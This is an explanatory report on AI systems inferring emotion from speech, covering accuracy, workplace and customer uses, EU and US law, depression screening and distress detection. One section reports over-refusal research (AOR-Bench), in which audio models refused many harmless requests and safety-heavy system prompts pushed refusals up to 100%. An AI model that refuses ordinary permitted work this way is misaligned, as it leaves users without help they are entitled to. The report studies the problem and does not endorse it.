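Suppose software analyzes employees' voices for signs that they intend to resign, and 50 of a company's 1,000 employees do. If its sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, it flags 40 of those 50 and 190 of the others. If managers stop offering training to everyone flagged, 40 people lose out because the software exposed their plans, and 190 because it was wrong about them. More accurate software would wrongly flag fewer people but expose more of those who plan to resign.

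More data does not necessarily correct a wrong label. An employee's customers might rate her warmth at 70 out of 100 on average, while the software scores her 15 points too low because of her accent. Its score also varies randomly from call to call, with a standard deviation of 20 points. After a single call, her manager might reasonably ignore the result. After 400 calls, the random error in her average has shrunk to about 1 point (20 divided by the square root of 400), so the manager has more reason to trust the score, but it has settled at about 55, still 15 points too low.

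Scores also change how people behave. Employees who know that software rates their warmth will try to sound warm, so the score increasingly measures how well they can earn a high score. They have to keep this up on every call, even when a calm, flat voice would serve the customer better. This can happen even if the software detects no emotion, because people respond to what they believe a machine can do, as with the lie detectors in the Oklahoma jail.

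### Advertising and always-listening devices

An article in the advertising trade publication MediaPost, *Meta Patent Tracks Emotions, Could Impact Ads* (July 2026), describes a patent held by Meta for a device that would record what people say, transcribe it and use AI to analyse their tone, pace, pauses and breathing. Companies patent many ideas that they never build, so the patent is evidence that Meta has considered tracking emotion from speech, not that its products do so.

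If a company built such a device, advertisers could profit from it even when it misjudged the wearer's feelings, as the example of the "lonely" callers showed. The device would also record a much wider range of speech, including family arguments and calls to the doctor, than an assistant that people open for a particular task.

Wearable devices that can record conversation already worry people. Reuters' *From smart glasses to AI pins* (2026) reports that companies hoping to replace the smartphone with smart glasses and AI pins are fuelling privacy fears that could slow adoption.

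Bystanders have the least control over such devices. Suppose someone wears an AI pin to dinner with five friends. The wearer has accepted the terms of service and can change the settings, while the friends have no account and may not know the pin is recording. A rule against inferring the user's own emotions would not protect the friends. The wearer could still ask on the way home, "Was Anna annoyed with me?" To answer, the assistant would have to infer a hidden emotion in someone who never agreed to talk to it.

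A developer could try to make the pin ignore everyone except the wearer. The pin would have to distinguish the wearer's voice from others, which usually means storing a template of that voice and processing everyone else's speech at least briefly. Deleting the other voices immediately, on the device, would be much better than uploading them, but the friends would have to trust the developer to do it.

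#### What voice anonymisation leaves in

Software can still detect emotion in a recording after the speaker's identity has been hidden. Voice anonymisation software alters a recording so that it sounds like someone else. In the 2024 VoicePrivacy Challenge, a research competition for such software, the organisers asked entrants to hide who was speaking while preserving the words and the speaker's emotional state. They checked whether the emotion was preserved by running an emotion classifier on the altered speech.

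This design makes sense because researchers who study emotion need recordings that still convey it, and because speech without expression sounds unnatural. It also means a company can keep a promise to anonymise voice data and still analyse mood. Anonymisation can protect people when the company wants only totals, such as the share of calls that sound angry. But disguising the voice achieves almost nothing if the file carries an employee number or a customer's account details, because the company can still attach the emotion label to a named person.

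### What workers think

Surveys in the United States suggest that most people dislike emotion inference by employers. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, about seven in ten adults opposed using AI to analyse employees' facial expressions. Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues (2023), in *Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, asked 395 US adults about emotion-detecting AI at work. About a third expected no benefit to themselves, about half raised privacy concerns, and more than a third feared that employers would accept incorrect inferences.

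These answers do not transfer directly to voice assistants, because Pew asked about faces and both surveys were about employers. People may feel differently about an assistant they chose and can switch off, particularly if it does not share the result. But some workers feared exposure and others feared error, which are the two kinds of harm described above.

### How the EU's AI Act defines emotion recognition

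The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets stricter rules for uses of AI that lawmakers consider riskier. It defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data here means personal data obtained by technically processing someone's physical or behavioural characteristics, including those of the voice.

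The Act distinguishes emotions from "readily apparent" expressions. According to the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, software that counts how often a newsreader smiles does not recognise emotion, but software that concludes the newsreader is happy does. Detecting a raised voice or a whisper is not emotion recognition either, unless it is used to infer a feeling. Physical states such as pain and fatigue don't count as emotions.

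Here is how these distinctions would probably apply to an assistant that an employer provides to staff:

| The assistant concludes | Does the workplace ban cover it? |
|---|---|
| "You are speaking quietly." | No, because this describes a readily apparent feature of the voice |
| "You sound tired." | Probably not, because fatigue is a physical state |
| "You sound sad." | Probably |
| "You are sad." | Yes |
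| "You are lying about being ill." | Unclear, because the ban mentions emotions but not intentions |

The law treats impressions, such as "you sound sad", more strictly than their scientific meaning would suggest. The Commission warns companies not to evade the ban by referring to attitudes instead of emotions, and says the ban covers a system that finds someone to be "showing" an angry attitude. Labelling scores "perceived sadness" would be more accurate, but probably would not exempt a developer from the ban.

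Fatigue creates the opposite problem. A flat voice can result from tiredness or sadness, and an assistant might say "tired" because the law permits it, even if the model inferred sadness. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes that people can easily mistake signs of pain or fatigue for signs of emotion.

The last row of the table depends on a difference in the Act's wording. The Act's general definition covers both emotions and intentions, but its ban at work and in education mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban extends to intentions, such as an employee's plan to resign. The Dutch data protection authority thinks it does.

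#### The gap for written text

Because the definition depends on biometric data, it leaves out emotion inferred from words alone. The European Commission's example is software that analyses the content of a written text. The way somebody types, however, does count as biometric data.

Because of this gap, whether the ban applies to a voice assistant seems to depend on how the assistant is built. An employer who wanted to know which employees were frustrated would fall under the ban if a speech-to-speech model judged their tone. A chained system could transcribe the same conversations and judge only the transcripts, which seems to be lawful under the ban, although data protection law would still apply. The earlier comparison of text-only and speech-only models on podcasts suggests that the chained system might be just as accurate.

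One defence of treating voice and text differently is that people choose their words more deliberately than their tone. Someone who writes "I'm furious" has disclosed an emotion, but a shaking voice may reveal one the speaker tried to hide. This defence is weaker when software infers frustration from polite messages, since the writer did not choose to disclose that either.

A separate EU law on platform work closes most of this gap for people who work through apps such as delivery platforms. It bans platforms from using automated systems to process any personal data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, whatever the source. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

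#### Two definitions of biometric data

A second dispute, over what counts as biometric data, could shrink the ban considerably. The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), counts data as biometric only if they allow or confirm someone's unique identification. The AI Act omits that condition. The European Commission therefore applies the wider definition to emotion recognition, so the ban can cover software that cannot tell one speaker from another.

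The Future of Privacy Forum points out that, under an introductory passage of the Act, "biometric data" should be interpreted in light of the GDPR. If courts followed the GDPR's narrower definition, systems that infer mood without being able to identify the speaker would escape the ban. That would defeat much of the ban's purpose, since an employer can usually tell from the telephone system whose call it is. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, so the question remains open. In the Budapest Bank case, the Hungarian regulator treated the emotion data as ordinary personal data, not biometric data.

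### The ban at work and in education

Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break the ban risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawmakers justified the ban by citing the technology's weak scientific basis and the imbalance of power between employers and workers or between schools and students.

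The European Commission interprets "workplace" widely, to include home offices, vehicles and video calls, and to protect volunteers, contractors and job applicants as well as employees. A call centre may not track its agents' anger from their voices. A company may not monitor the emotional tone of its video meetings, even to prevent conflict. However, an employee may use emotion recognition for their own training if the results never reach the personnel department and cannot affect their assessment or promotion.

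The same approach applies in education. Anyone may use a language-learning app that infers emotion, but a school may not require its students to use it. Student actors may practise role-play with such software, as long as the results don't affect their marks. In these examples, the Commission allows the inference when it benefits the person being analysed and nobody with power over them can use the result. This is close to the distinction between responding to someone's emotions and surveilling them.

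#### The medical and safety exceptions

The exceptions are narrow. A therapeutic use counts as medical only if it involves a certified medical device. An employer may not monitor stress, burnout or depression for the sake of wellbeing, so a voice assistant may not warn a company's health team that an employee sounds depressed. The Commission allows emotion recognition that helps autistic people or makes work and study more accessible to people who are blind or deaf, for instance by helping an employee understand colleagues' emotions.

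Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft or fraud does not qualify. An employer might measure the stress of somebody who handles dangerous chemicals, but may not then use the data to judge their performance. Even a permitted use must be strictly necessary, with limits on how long it lasts and whom it covers. The employer must also consider whether a less intrusive method would work. Continuous voice monitoring would be hard to justify if a worker could press a button to ask for a break.

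### Customers and manipulation

The ban does not protect customers. A call centre may track its callers' anger, for example to help its agents cope, even though it may not track the agents' own anger. The European Commission also says the ban does not cover analysing customers' voice messages, including those to virtual voice assistants, for personalised messages and advertising.

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, had wanted a broader rule. They argued in a joint opinion that inferring people's emotions with AI was "highly undesirable" and should be prohibited, with exceptions for uses such as health and research. In *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition Under EU AI Act*, the campaign group EPIC called emotion recognition at work and school a form of mass surveillance that lacks scientific support. The scientific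 objection also applies to customers, because detecting sadness from a voice is no more reliable in a shop than in an office.

The argument for treating customers differently therefore has to rest on power. A customer can usually hang up, and may get better help if the company notices that they are upset. This is persuasive for someone ordering shoes, but much less so for someone disputing an insurance claim or asking a lender for more time, who needs something from the company and cannot easily go elsewhere.

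Customers and staff speak on the same calls, but a company could record each speaker on a separate channel and analyse only the customer's. *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025), on the website Technology's Legal Edge, uses sales calls as one of its two case studies. Wolters Kluwer's legal commentary *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* places call-centre customers and shop clients outside the EU AI Act's workplace ban.

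Separate channels solve only part of the problem. A manager could rank agents by how many of their customers sound angry at the end of a call. Because the software infers only the customers' emotions, the ranking seems to fall outside the wording of the ban, but it still judges staff by an unreliable emotion score. An agent who handles complaints would rank below one who takes orders, however well they both worked.

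#### When does the Act forbid manipulation?

The Act also bans some manipulative systems in every setting, including those aimed at customers. One prohibition covers systems that use manipulative, deceptive or subliminal techniques to seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, or that have this effect. Another covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities caused by age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

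The requirement of significant harm excludes many of the cases discussed earlier. On most philosophical accounts, an assistant that offers a companion service to someone who sounds lonely exploits a weakness, but a small monthly fee would probably not count as significant harm. It is also uncertain whether a lonely evening is a "social situation". The case would be stronger if the assistant repeatedly persuaded an isolated elderly user to spend their savings. Keeping someone on a call for another 90 seconds would almost certainly be lawful under these provisions, though consumer protection law might still apply.

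### Which EU duties apply in December 2026?

Outside work and education, the Act classes emotion recognition as "high-risk". Such systems are allowed, but their developers must manage risks, document how the system works, enable human oversight and declare its accuracy. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by 16 months, mainly because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were not ready.

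| Rule | Start date | In force on 5 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on emotion inference at work and in education | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
| Bans on harmful manipulation and exploitation | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
| Duty to tell people that emotion recognition is in use | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 | No |

A business that analyses callers' emotions today must therefore tell them so, but does not yet have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm that the duty to inform has applied since August. The postponement law gave existing systems more time to comply with the rule on marking AI-generated content, but not with this duty. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), regulators will judge compliance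 by the Commission's guidelines because a voluntary code of practice on transparency does not cover the duty.

Notice would have fixed one of Budapest Bank's failings, because callers would have known about the analysis, but it would not have given them a choice. Someone calling about a blocked bank card can hardly hang up after hearing "we may analyse your voice for emotion". Any right to refuse has to come from the GDPR.

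Bystanders may never be notified. The duty to notify falls on whoever uses the system under their own authority, and the Act exempts people who use it for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who wears an AI pin to dinner would therefore have no duty under the Act to warn the other guests. The company that runs the service might have that duty, if it counts as a user of its own system, but it has no obvious way to reach the guests.

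#### Older systems and the meaning of accuracy

The high-risk duties also exempt systems already on the market before 2 December 2027, unless their design later changes significantly. A company could release an emotion-scoring tool for call centres in November 2027 and avoid these duties indefinitely if it kept the design largely the same. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption may help makers of voice assistants less, because they replace their models often, but regulators will have to decide when a new model counts as a significant change.

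Once the duties apply, the accuracy figures that developers must declare could mislead buyers. The Act does not specify which ground truth a developer must use for emotions, so a developer could report only how well its system matches observers' labels. A useful declaration would state whose labels the developer used and also report how well the system matches what speakers say they felt.

### Does the Act cover an ordinary voice assistant?

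The Act is harder to apply to a general-purpose voice assistant than to a call-centre tool sold to detect anger, because the definition covers systems whose purpose is to infer emotion. A speech-to-speech model may pick up a user's mood as a by-product of processing speech. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban applies when emotion inference is only a secondary function, as in software that mainly transcribes meetings but can also report how participants feel.

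The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) state that the EU AI Act does not specifically class language-based AI companions as high-risk, but a companion could be high-risk if its developer intended it to infer emotions from voice or video calls. The final version was due by the end of 2026, according to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*.

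Under the Act, a system's intended purpose includes the uses its developer describes in instructions and advertising. A regulator could therefore treat OpenAI's and Google's descriptions of emotionally responsive voices as evidence that their models are meant to infer emotion. But OpenAI could reply that a model can recognise frustration from a user's words, which are not biometric data.

Companies could also easily evade a test based on advertising. If two companies sold assistants that respond to a sad voice in the same way, only the one that advertised the feature might have to tell its users. The tests for silent use described earlier would give regulators better evidence because they do not depend on what the company calls the feature.

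#### Private feedback

The draft guidelines' high-risk examples also include a smartwatch that uses the wearer's voice and heart rate to track moods and suggest improvements. The European Commission calls the inference intrusive and considers it irrelevant whether the system shows the results only to the wearer.

This is stricter than defining surveillance by whether inferences are stored, disclosed or used to make decisions. The strictness is partly justified, because a watch can mislead its wearer about their feelings, and a private record can leak or change hands when a company is sold. But people who buy a mood tracker have asked for the inference, unlike a caller whom a bank analyses in secret. Treating both as high-risk could make the developer of a careful, private tool meet much the same requirements as a company that profiles its customers.

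### Lie-detector and therapy laws in the United States

US federal law restricts lie detection more clearly than emotion inference. Under the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, most private employers may not require or ask employees or job applicants to take a lie-detector test. The Act's definition of a lie detector includes voice stress analysers and similar devices used to give an opinion on someone's honesty. Government employers are exempt.

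The law restricts voice stress analysis more than the polygraph. A private employer investigating a theft may, under strict conditions, ask a suspected employee to take a polygraph test, but this exception does not cover voice stress analysis. Excluding it fits the evidence, since voice stress analysis did no better than chance in the jail study.

An employer's voice assistant that reported "this employee is probably lying about being ill" could therefore break US federal law. One that reported "this employee sounds anxious" probably would not, because that is not an opinion about honesty. The EU's workplace ban, by contrast, clearly covers inferring anxiety, but it is unclear whether it covers inferring that someone is lying. Under the US law, an employer who treated an anxiety score as evidence of dishonesty would be using the software as a lie detector, even if its maker did not describe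 it as one.

California goes further in Section 637.3 of its Penal Code, which forbids using a system that examines "voice prints or other voice stress patterns" to determine whether someone's statements are true, unless that person agreed in writing beforehand. The rule protects customers as well as employees, though it exempts the police. An injured person can sue for their actual losses or $1,000, whichever is greater, so a company that analysed a million calls this way without written consent could face very large claims.

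Customers of financial companies have used the section to challenge software that verifies callers by their voices, arguing that checking whether a caller is the account holder amounts to testing the truth of what the caller says. Those cases concern identity rather than emotion. The section would more closely fit an assistant that told a user "your voice shows that you aren't really fine", since the assistant would be using the voice to judge whether a statement was true. A court would still have to decide whether the model had examined "voice stress patterns", a phrase that lawmakers wrote with much older machines in mind. An assistant that said only "you sound sad", without commenting on the user's honesty, would be harder to challenge.

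Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, passed in August 2025, bars licensed therapists from letting AI detect clients' emotions or mental states, talk to clients therapeutically or make treatment decisions on its own. Therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling. Violations carry fines of up to $10,000 each.

The EU allows a certified medical device to infer emotion even at work, where it otherwise bans the practice, while Illinois forbids therapists to use software to infer their clients' emotions. The Illinois rule prevents a therapist from relying on a machine's doubtful interpretation of a client's voice, but it also rules out careful uses, such as treating the software's inference as a prompt to ask a question. Because the rule applies to licensed professionals, a general-purpose assistant that comments on a user's mood without offering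 therapy may face fewer restrictions than a therapist who is trained to check whether the comment is right.

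## What would be lost if assistants refused?

People who want to know how they sound would lose the most if assistants refused to infer emotion from the voice, because a transcript leaves out most of what they are asking about. Medical screening would lose less, since a short questionnaire is more accurate than current voice software. The value of noticing distress that a user never mentions is harder to judge, because it depends on how often the assistant is right and what it does next.

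### Ordinary courtesy

A user might ask, in a breaking voice, to cancel a dinner reservation for two. An assistant that considers only the words might reply, "Done! Any other fun plans this weekend?" A human receptionist would have spoken gently. An assistant that ignores the user's voice still isn't neutral, because it has to answer in some tone, and a cheerful one is a guess about what the user would welcome.

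A calmer default would avoid the worst of these mistakes without inferring emotion. "Done. Is there anything else?" suits a user who is heartbroken as well as one who has found a better restaurant. The assistant can also respond to the sound itself by answering quietly when a user speaks quietly, which is considerate whether the user is sad or sitting beside a sleeping child. It can give shorter steps to someone who has asked the same question twice. Wang and colleagues tested a related case, where a user asks about something private while other people are audible and the assistant should warn the user or postpone the answer. To do this, the assistant has to detect the other voices but doesn't need to infer the user's feelings.

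Refusal would still rule out some warmth, such as sharing the excitement of a user who sounds thrilled while dictating a dull email, but for most users the loss is probably small. The research on emotionally responsive assistants described earlier did not measure how much users gain from this warmth. Any gain also has to be weighed against misplaced sympathy. For example, a user with a cold will soon tire of an assistant that mistakes their hoarse voice for sadness and consoles them whenever they check the weather.

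### People who ask how they sound

A manager rehearsing a talk may want to know whether she sounds bored. An autistic man whose colleagues have called him rude may want to know whether a message he recorded sounds angry. Both know what they feel and are asking how they will sound to other people, rather than asking the assistant to identify their emotions.

Existing technology is best suited to requests from users who want to know how they sound to other people. Developers train speech emotion recognition on listeners' judgments, which are the right ground truth for that question. Even listeners' biases become useful. If most people mistake an autistic speaker's level intonation for irritation, a system that has learned the same mistake can warn him that he may sound irritated to others.

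The system can still be wrong about what listeners would hear, as the low scores on podcast speech show. A good answer would therefore describe how listeners are likely to disagree, for example "some people might hear this as annoyed, others as tired". It should also let the speaker decide whether to change anything, since the listeners may be the ones who need to adjust.

Almost all of this benefit depends on the audio. A transcript can show filler words and, if it includes timings, speaking rate and pauses, but it cannot show a sharp tone. An assistant that refused only to interpret emotion could still describe the sound: "You spoke at 190 words a minute, and your pitch hardly changed in the last part." An experienced speaker could use that description, but the autistic man might not be able to, because inferring "people will think I'm angry" from pitch and tempo may be the step he finds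 difficult.

A harder case is a user who plays a voicemail and asks, "Is my sister annoyed with me?" The assistant could offer an impression ("many people would hear impatience, but she may have been in a hurry") and suggest asking her. The EU's AI Act leaves room for this kind of help, even at work. However, the risk of error is greater here than in rehearsal, and someone who relies on an assistant because they find tone hard to interpret will also have trouble noticing its mistakes.

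### When caution spreads to harmless requests

A rule meant to stop an assistant from saying "you are sad" could also stop it from answering the manager. Audio models already often refuse harmless or helpful requests, which is called over-refusal. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 of these models on requests that sound harmful by themselves but are harmless given the background noise, such as the sounds of a sports event, a video game or an emergency response. People who checked a sample of the requests judged 92% harmful without the background noise and 95% harmless with it.

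Every model refused some of the harmless recordings. The average rate ranged from 18% for Qwen2-Audio to 66% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with OpenAI's GPT-Audio at 43%. Refusing more harmless recordings did not necessarily make a model safer. The benchmark's combined score implies that Qwen2-Audio and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each refused about 83% of the requests that were harmful without the background.

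Yang and colleagues also varied the speaker's emotion, which made little difference to refusal rates. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 66% of requests in a neutral voice, 67% in a fearful one and 69% in a happy one. Qwen3-Omni instead refused more requests in a neutral voice (50%) than in a fearful or happy one (about 45% each). The researchers found no consistent pattern across models and suggest that current models may not perceive such cues well enough to react to them.

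The operator's instructions mattered much more. A system prompt that stressed safety produced the most refusals, up to 100%. When the researchers instead told models to consider the background and the speaker's likely intent before deciding, GPT-Audio's refusals of harmless requests fell from 43% to 18%.

AOR-Bench contains no questions about emotion, so it doesn't measure how often a model told not to infer feelings would refuse to help someone rehearsing a talk. It does suggest that broadly telling a model to be careful would be a bad way to prevent unwanted inferences. The manager's request superficially resembles a forbidden one, just as a player shouting about an attack in a video game resembles someone planning a real attack.

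### Screening for depression by voice

The medical argument for listening to the voice is that doctors seldom screen for depression, and software could help them do it more often. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends screening adults wherever follow-up care is available, but some estimates put screening at less than 4% of primary care visits. Software that analysed an ordinary conversation would take no extra time, and it could be worthwhile even with some errors if most patients would otherwise not be screened.

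*Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* (Mazur, Costantino and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest tests of whether software can detect signs of depression from a person's voice. The researchers recruited 14,898 adults in the United States and Canada through social media. Each person answered the question "How was your day?" aloud for at least 25 seconds and completed the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire on depression symptoms. A score of 10 or more out of 27 counted as moderate to severe depression. The researchers trained software from the company Kintsugi on 10,442 of the recordings and tested it on the other 4,456.

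Sensitivity was 71.3% and specificity was 73.5%. These figures leave out 920 people, about a fifth of the test group, for whom the software gave no result because its output was too uncertain. The software missed 41% of men and 26% of women with high questionnaire scores, and it wrongly flagged 16% of men and 31% of women with low scores. Three of the five researchers worked for Kintsugi and owned shares in it.

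The study tested the software against the questionnaire, so it does not show that a voice reveals depression that people hide. Anyone who felt depressed but denied it on the form counted as not depressed, and if the software flagged that person, the result was scored as an error.

#### What would happen to 100,000 users?

Just over 45% of the people in the study had high questionnaire scores, probably because people with depression were more likely to volunteer. Mazur and colleagues put the prevalence of major depressive episodes in the United States at 8.6%. The table applies the software's sensitivity and specificity to 100,000 people at each base rate, assuming that the software gives everyone a result.

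| | Base rate of 8.6% | Base rate of 45% |
|---|---|---|
| People with depression | 8,600 | 45,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 6,132 | 32,085 |
| Missed | 2,468 | 12,915 |
| Wrongly flagged | 24,221 | 14,575 |
| Positive predictive value | 20% | 69% |

At the lower base rate, only about one in five of the software's flags is correct. At the higher rate, which a clinic for people already seeking help might approach, more than two-thirds are correct. A consumer assistant would be closer to the lower rate.

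Screening a user's voice for depression can also harm the people it misses. A depressed user who hears "no signs of depression" may put off seeing a doctor. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, heard at a meeting on digital mental health tools that the risks include delayed detection of a crisis.

#### Later tests

Kintsugi has since closed. In *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, its founder, Grace Chang, announced that the company would publicly release the work it had spent $30 million on. The release allowed outsiders to test a Kintsugi model trained on calls from about 35,000 people. *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument* (Wiley, Schwoebel and colleagues, 2026) applied the model to two existing collections of interviews and to recordings of pregnant women.

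On the interviews, the model had an accuracy index of about 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing. If its scores follow bell curves with equal spread, it would classify about 65% of people correctly at a balanced cut-off. Among the pregnant women, its accuracy index was 0.51 against one questionnaire, no better than chance, and 0.65 against another.

The questionnaires may explain the difference. The first, a shorter version of the PHQ-9, gives more weight to physical symptoms, which pregnancy can cause by itself. The second concentrates on feelings. The model's scores were weakly related to how often the women reported crying, sadness and feeling overwhelmed, but not to their physical symptoms. Defenders of voice analysis could take this as a sign that the model detects emotional distress and not just tiredness, although the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance and only the result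 for crying survived a correction for the number of tests.

Other results are more favourable. *ML-based detection of depressive profile through voice analysis in WhatsApp™ audio messages* reports accuracy comparable to that of the PHQ-9 among Brazilian Portuguese speakers, but acknowledges that its sample had limited diversity. Such claims need testing on new groups, which rarely happens. Uy, Shaaban and Arnaout (2026), in *Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health*, reviewed 68 studies with a median of 104 participants. Only two checked their results on independent data, and only three recorded people passively as they went about their day, the setting closest to an assistant listening in ordinary conversation.

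#### Would a questionnaire do better?

Asking people about their symptoms preserves most of the benefit of screening. Wiley and colleagues cite a combined analysis in which the PHQ-9's sensitivity and specificity were both 85% compared with a clinical interview. At a base rate of 8.6%, the questionnaire would correctly flag 7,310 of the 100,000 people and wrongly flag 13,710. The voice software would correctly flag over 1,000 fewer people and wrongly flag about 10,500 more.

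This comparison favors the software because Mazur and colleagues tested it against the questionnaire, not an interview. If the voice provides no information about depression beyond what the questionnaire captures, the software's errors add to the questionnaire's, and its sensitivity compared with an interview would be about 65% and its specificity 67%. Its accuracy could be higher if it detects signs of depression that the questionnaire misses, but a study would have to show that.

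An assistant could offer to ask the nine questions aloud. Some people would decline or answer falsely. A voice test might reach them, but they are also the people who have most clearly chosen not to share the information. In slides for the FDA, Kintsugi described software that runs in the background of a medical call, gives the clinician a cue, and is "invisible to the patient". A patient who does not know about the test cannot refuse it or mention having a cold. Telling patients about it would take a few seconds.

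Voice analysis is easier to justify when a patient with a known illness agrees to regular monitoring. Uy and colleagues found two studies that analysed the daily phone calls of people with bipolar disorder. These patients have a high risk of relapse, and the software can compare each patient's speech with their own earlier speech. A rule for general-purpose assistants need not prevent this, because the patient has asked for it and a clinician can check the result.

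### Noticing distress and deciding what to do

The most serious objection to refusal is that an assistant might fail to help someone who is in danger but does not say so. If a user is sobbing while asking for a bus timetable, it would be callous for the assistant to read out departure times and nothing else. But people recognise sobbing across languages, so the assistant could respond to the sound without inferring a hidden emotion. It could say, "It sounds as though you're crying. Do you want to talk, or shall I find the bus?" Refusal would matter more for subdued distress, where the evidence that software can detect it is weakest.

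Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations involve a user in crisis, and 60 of those users mention it. The assistant can respond to their words. A hypothetical voice detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would be far better than the depression software. It would flag 36 of the 40 users who don't mention their crisis, but also 4,995 people who are not in crisis, so fewer than 1% of these flags would be correct.

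The result may still be good if the assistant responds by asking "How are you doing today?" Suppose half of the 36 silent users then say they are in trouble, and one in 500 of the others says something that is mistaken for a crisis. The assistant would find 18 people it would otherwise have missed and raise about 10 false alarms. The user's answer serves as a more accurate second test, which polygraph screening for spies lacks.

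If half of the silent users answered honestly, asking everyone an open question would find 20 people instead of 18, but the assistant would have to ask nearly 100,000 people instead of about 5,000. The voice detector therefore mainly reduces the number of unnecessary questions. That has some value, because users would soon stop answering a question that ended every conversation. If the detector had the depression software's specificity, the assistant would question more than 26,000 people needlessly, and much of the advantage would disappear.

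#### The cost of a false alarm

Whether to act on a flag depends on the harm a mistake would do. If *p* is the probability that the flag is correct, acting is worthwhile when:

*p* × (benefit of acting on a correct flag) > (1 − *p*) × (harm of acting on a wrong one)

A gentle question passes this test even when *p* is low, because a user who is fine can say so and continue the conversation. The harm stays small as long as the question doesn't assume the answer, as "why are you so sad?" does, and isn't asked too often. If the depression software analysed five conversations with a user who was not depressed, and its errors were independent, it would have a 79% chance of wrongly flagging that user at least once. In practice, the errors would probably cluster, and people with naturally flat voices would be asked repeatedly.

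Calling the police based only on a voice flag would fail the test. In the example, officers would visit 4,995 people who were not in crisis to reach 36 who were. An unexpected visit can frighten a household, reveal a private conversation to the neighbours or end in violence. Users who heard of such visits might stop talking to the assistant about suicide, including those who now speak openly.

A stored label does harm more slowly, when someone acts on it months later, and it can outlast the company that created it. According to the Cincinnati Enquirer's *AI startup featured in Enquirer investigation vacates office, shuts down website*, more than 80 schools in Cincinnati used an app that analysed counselling sessions to assess students' risk of suicide. Its maker, Clarigent Health, appears to have closed its office and website in early 2025. A student with a mistaken assessment in a school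 file might then have found nobody at the company to explain it.

### Laws that require companions to look for distress

China, New York and California already require some chatbots, mainly AI companions, to detect when users are in danger. None of their laws explicitly requires companies to analyse tone of voice.

#### China

China's rules on "human-like" AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover services that simulate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, including by voice. According to the Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the rules exclude customer service, work assistants and similar products that do not involve such interaction, so they would not cover an assistant that only rearranges appointments.

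Under Article 13 of China's AI companion rules, a provider that discovers a user is having extreme mood swings must promptly produce calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If a user clearly shows signs of a life-threatening situation such as suicide or self-harm, or faces a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Fines can reach 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) when a violation harms someone's life or health, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

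An earlier draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), would have required providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the product, and to have a person take over the conversation if a user explicitly proposed suicide. The final text contains neither requirement, but the state news agency Xinhua (2026) still summarised the final rules as requiring platforms to "detect emotional distress".

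Analysing words would probably satisfy the higher duty in most cases, because a user who says "I'm going to kill myself" has clearly shown the danger. It is less clear that this would satisfy the lower duty, which applies when a provider "discovers" extreme mood swings. A regulator might argue that a company has discovered one if its model processes audio of a user screaming. However, the text does not oblige the provider to search for faint signs of sadness. The higher duty also involves calling a relative, so a detector with many false alarms would be a poor way to trigger it.

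#### New York and California

New York's law on AI companions has applied since 5 November 2025. It forbids anyone to operate one without a protocol that makes "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal ideation or self-harm "expressed by a user" and refers the user to a crisis service, such as the 988 hotline (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). Penalties can reach $15,000 a day (Mitrani, *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*).

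California's SB 243 became law on 13 October 2025 and took effect at the start of 2026. It requires a similar protocol and referral when users express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a companion chatbot. From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year on their protocols to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, according to Plural Policy (2025). Amendments exempted smart speakers, which many people use to talk to an assistant, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

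In both states, a system that recognises suicidal statements in a transcript would probably satisfy the law. A user can "express" despair through tone, and a court could one day decide that reasonable efforts include listening for it, but the wording fits statements much better than a flat voice. California also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" (LegiScan, *CA SB243*), which for now favours words and direct questions. Few voice studies have been tested on independent data, so an operator would find it hard to defend a voice detector as evidence-based. Both laws also require operators to respond to a detection with a referral, which does little harm to someone who did not need it.

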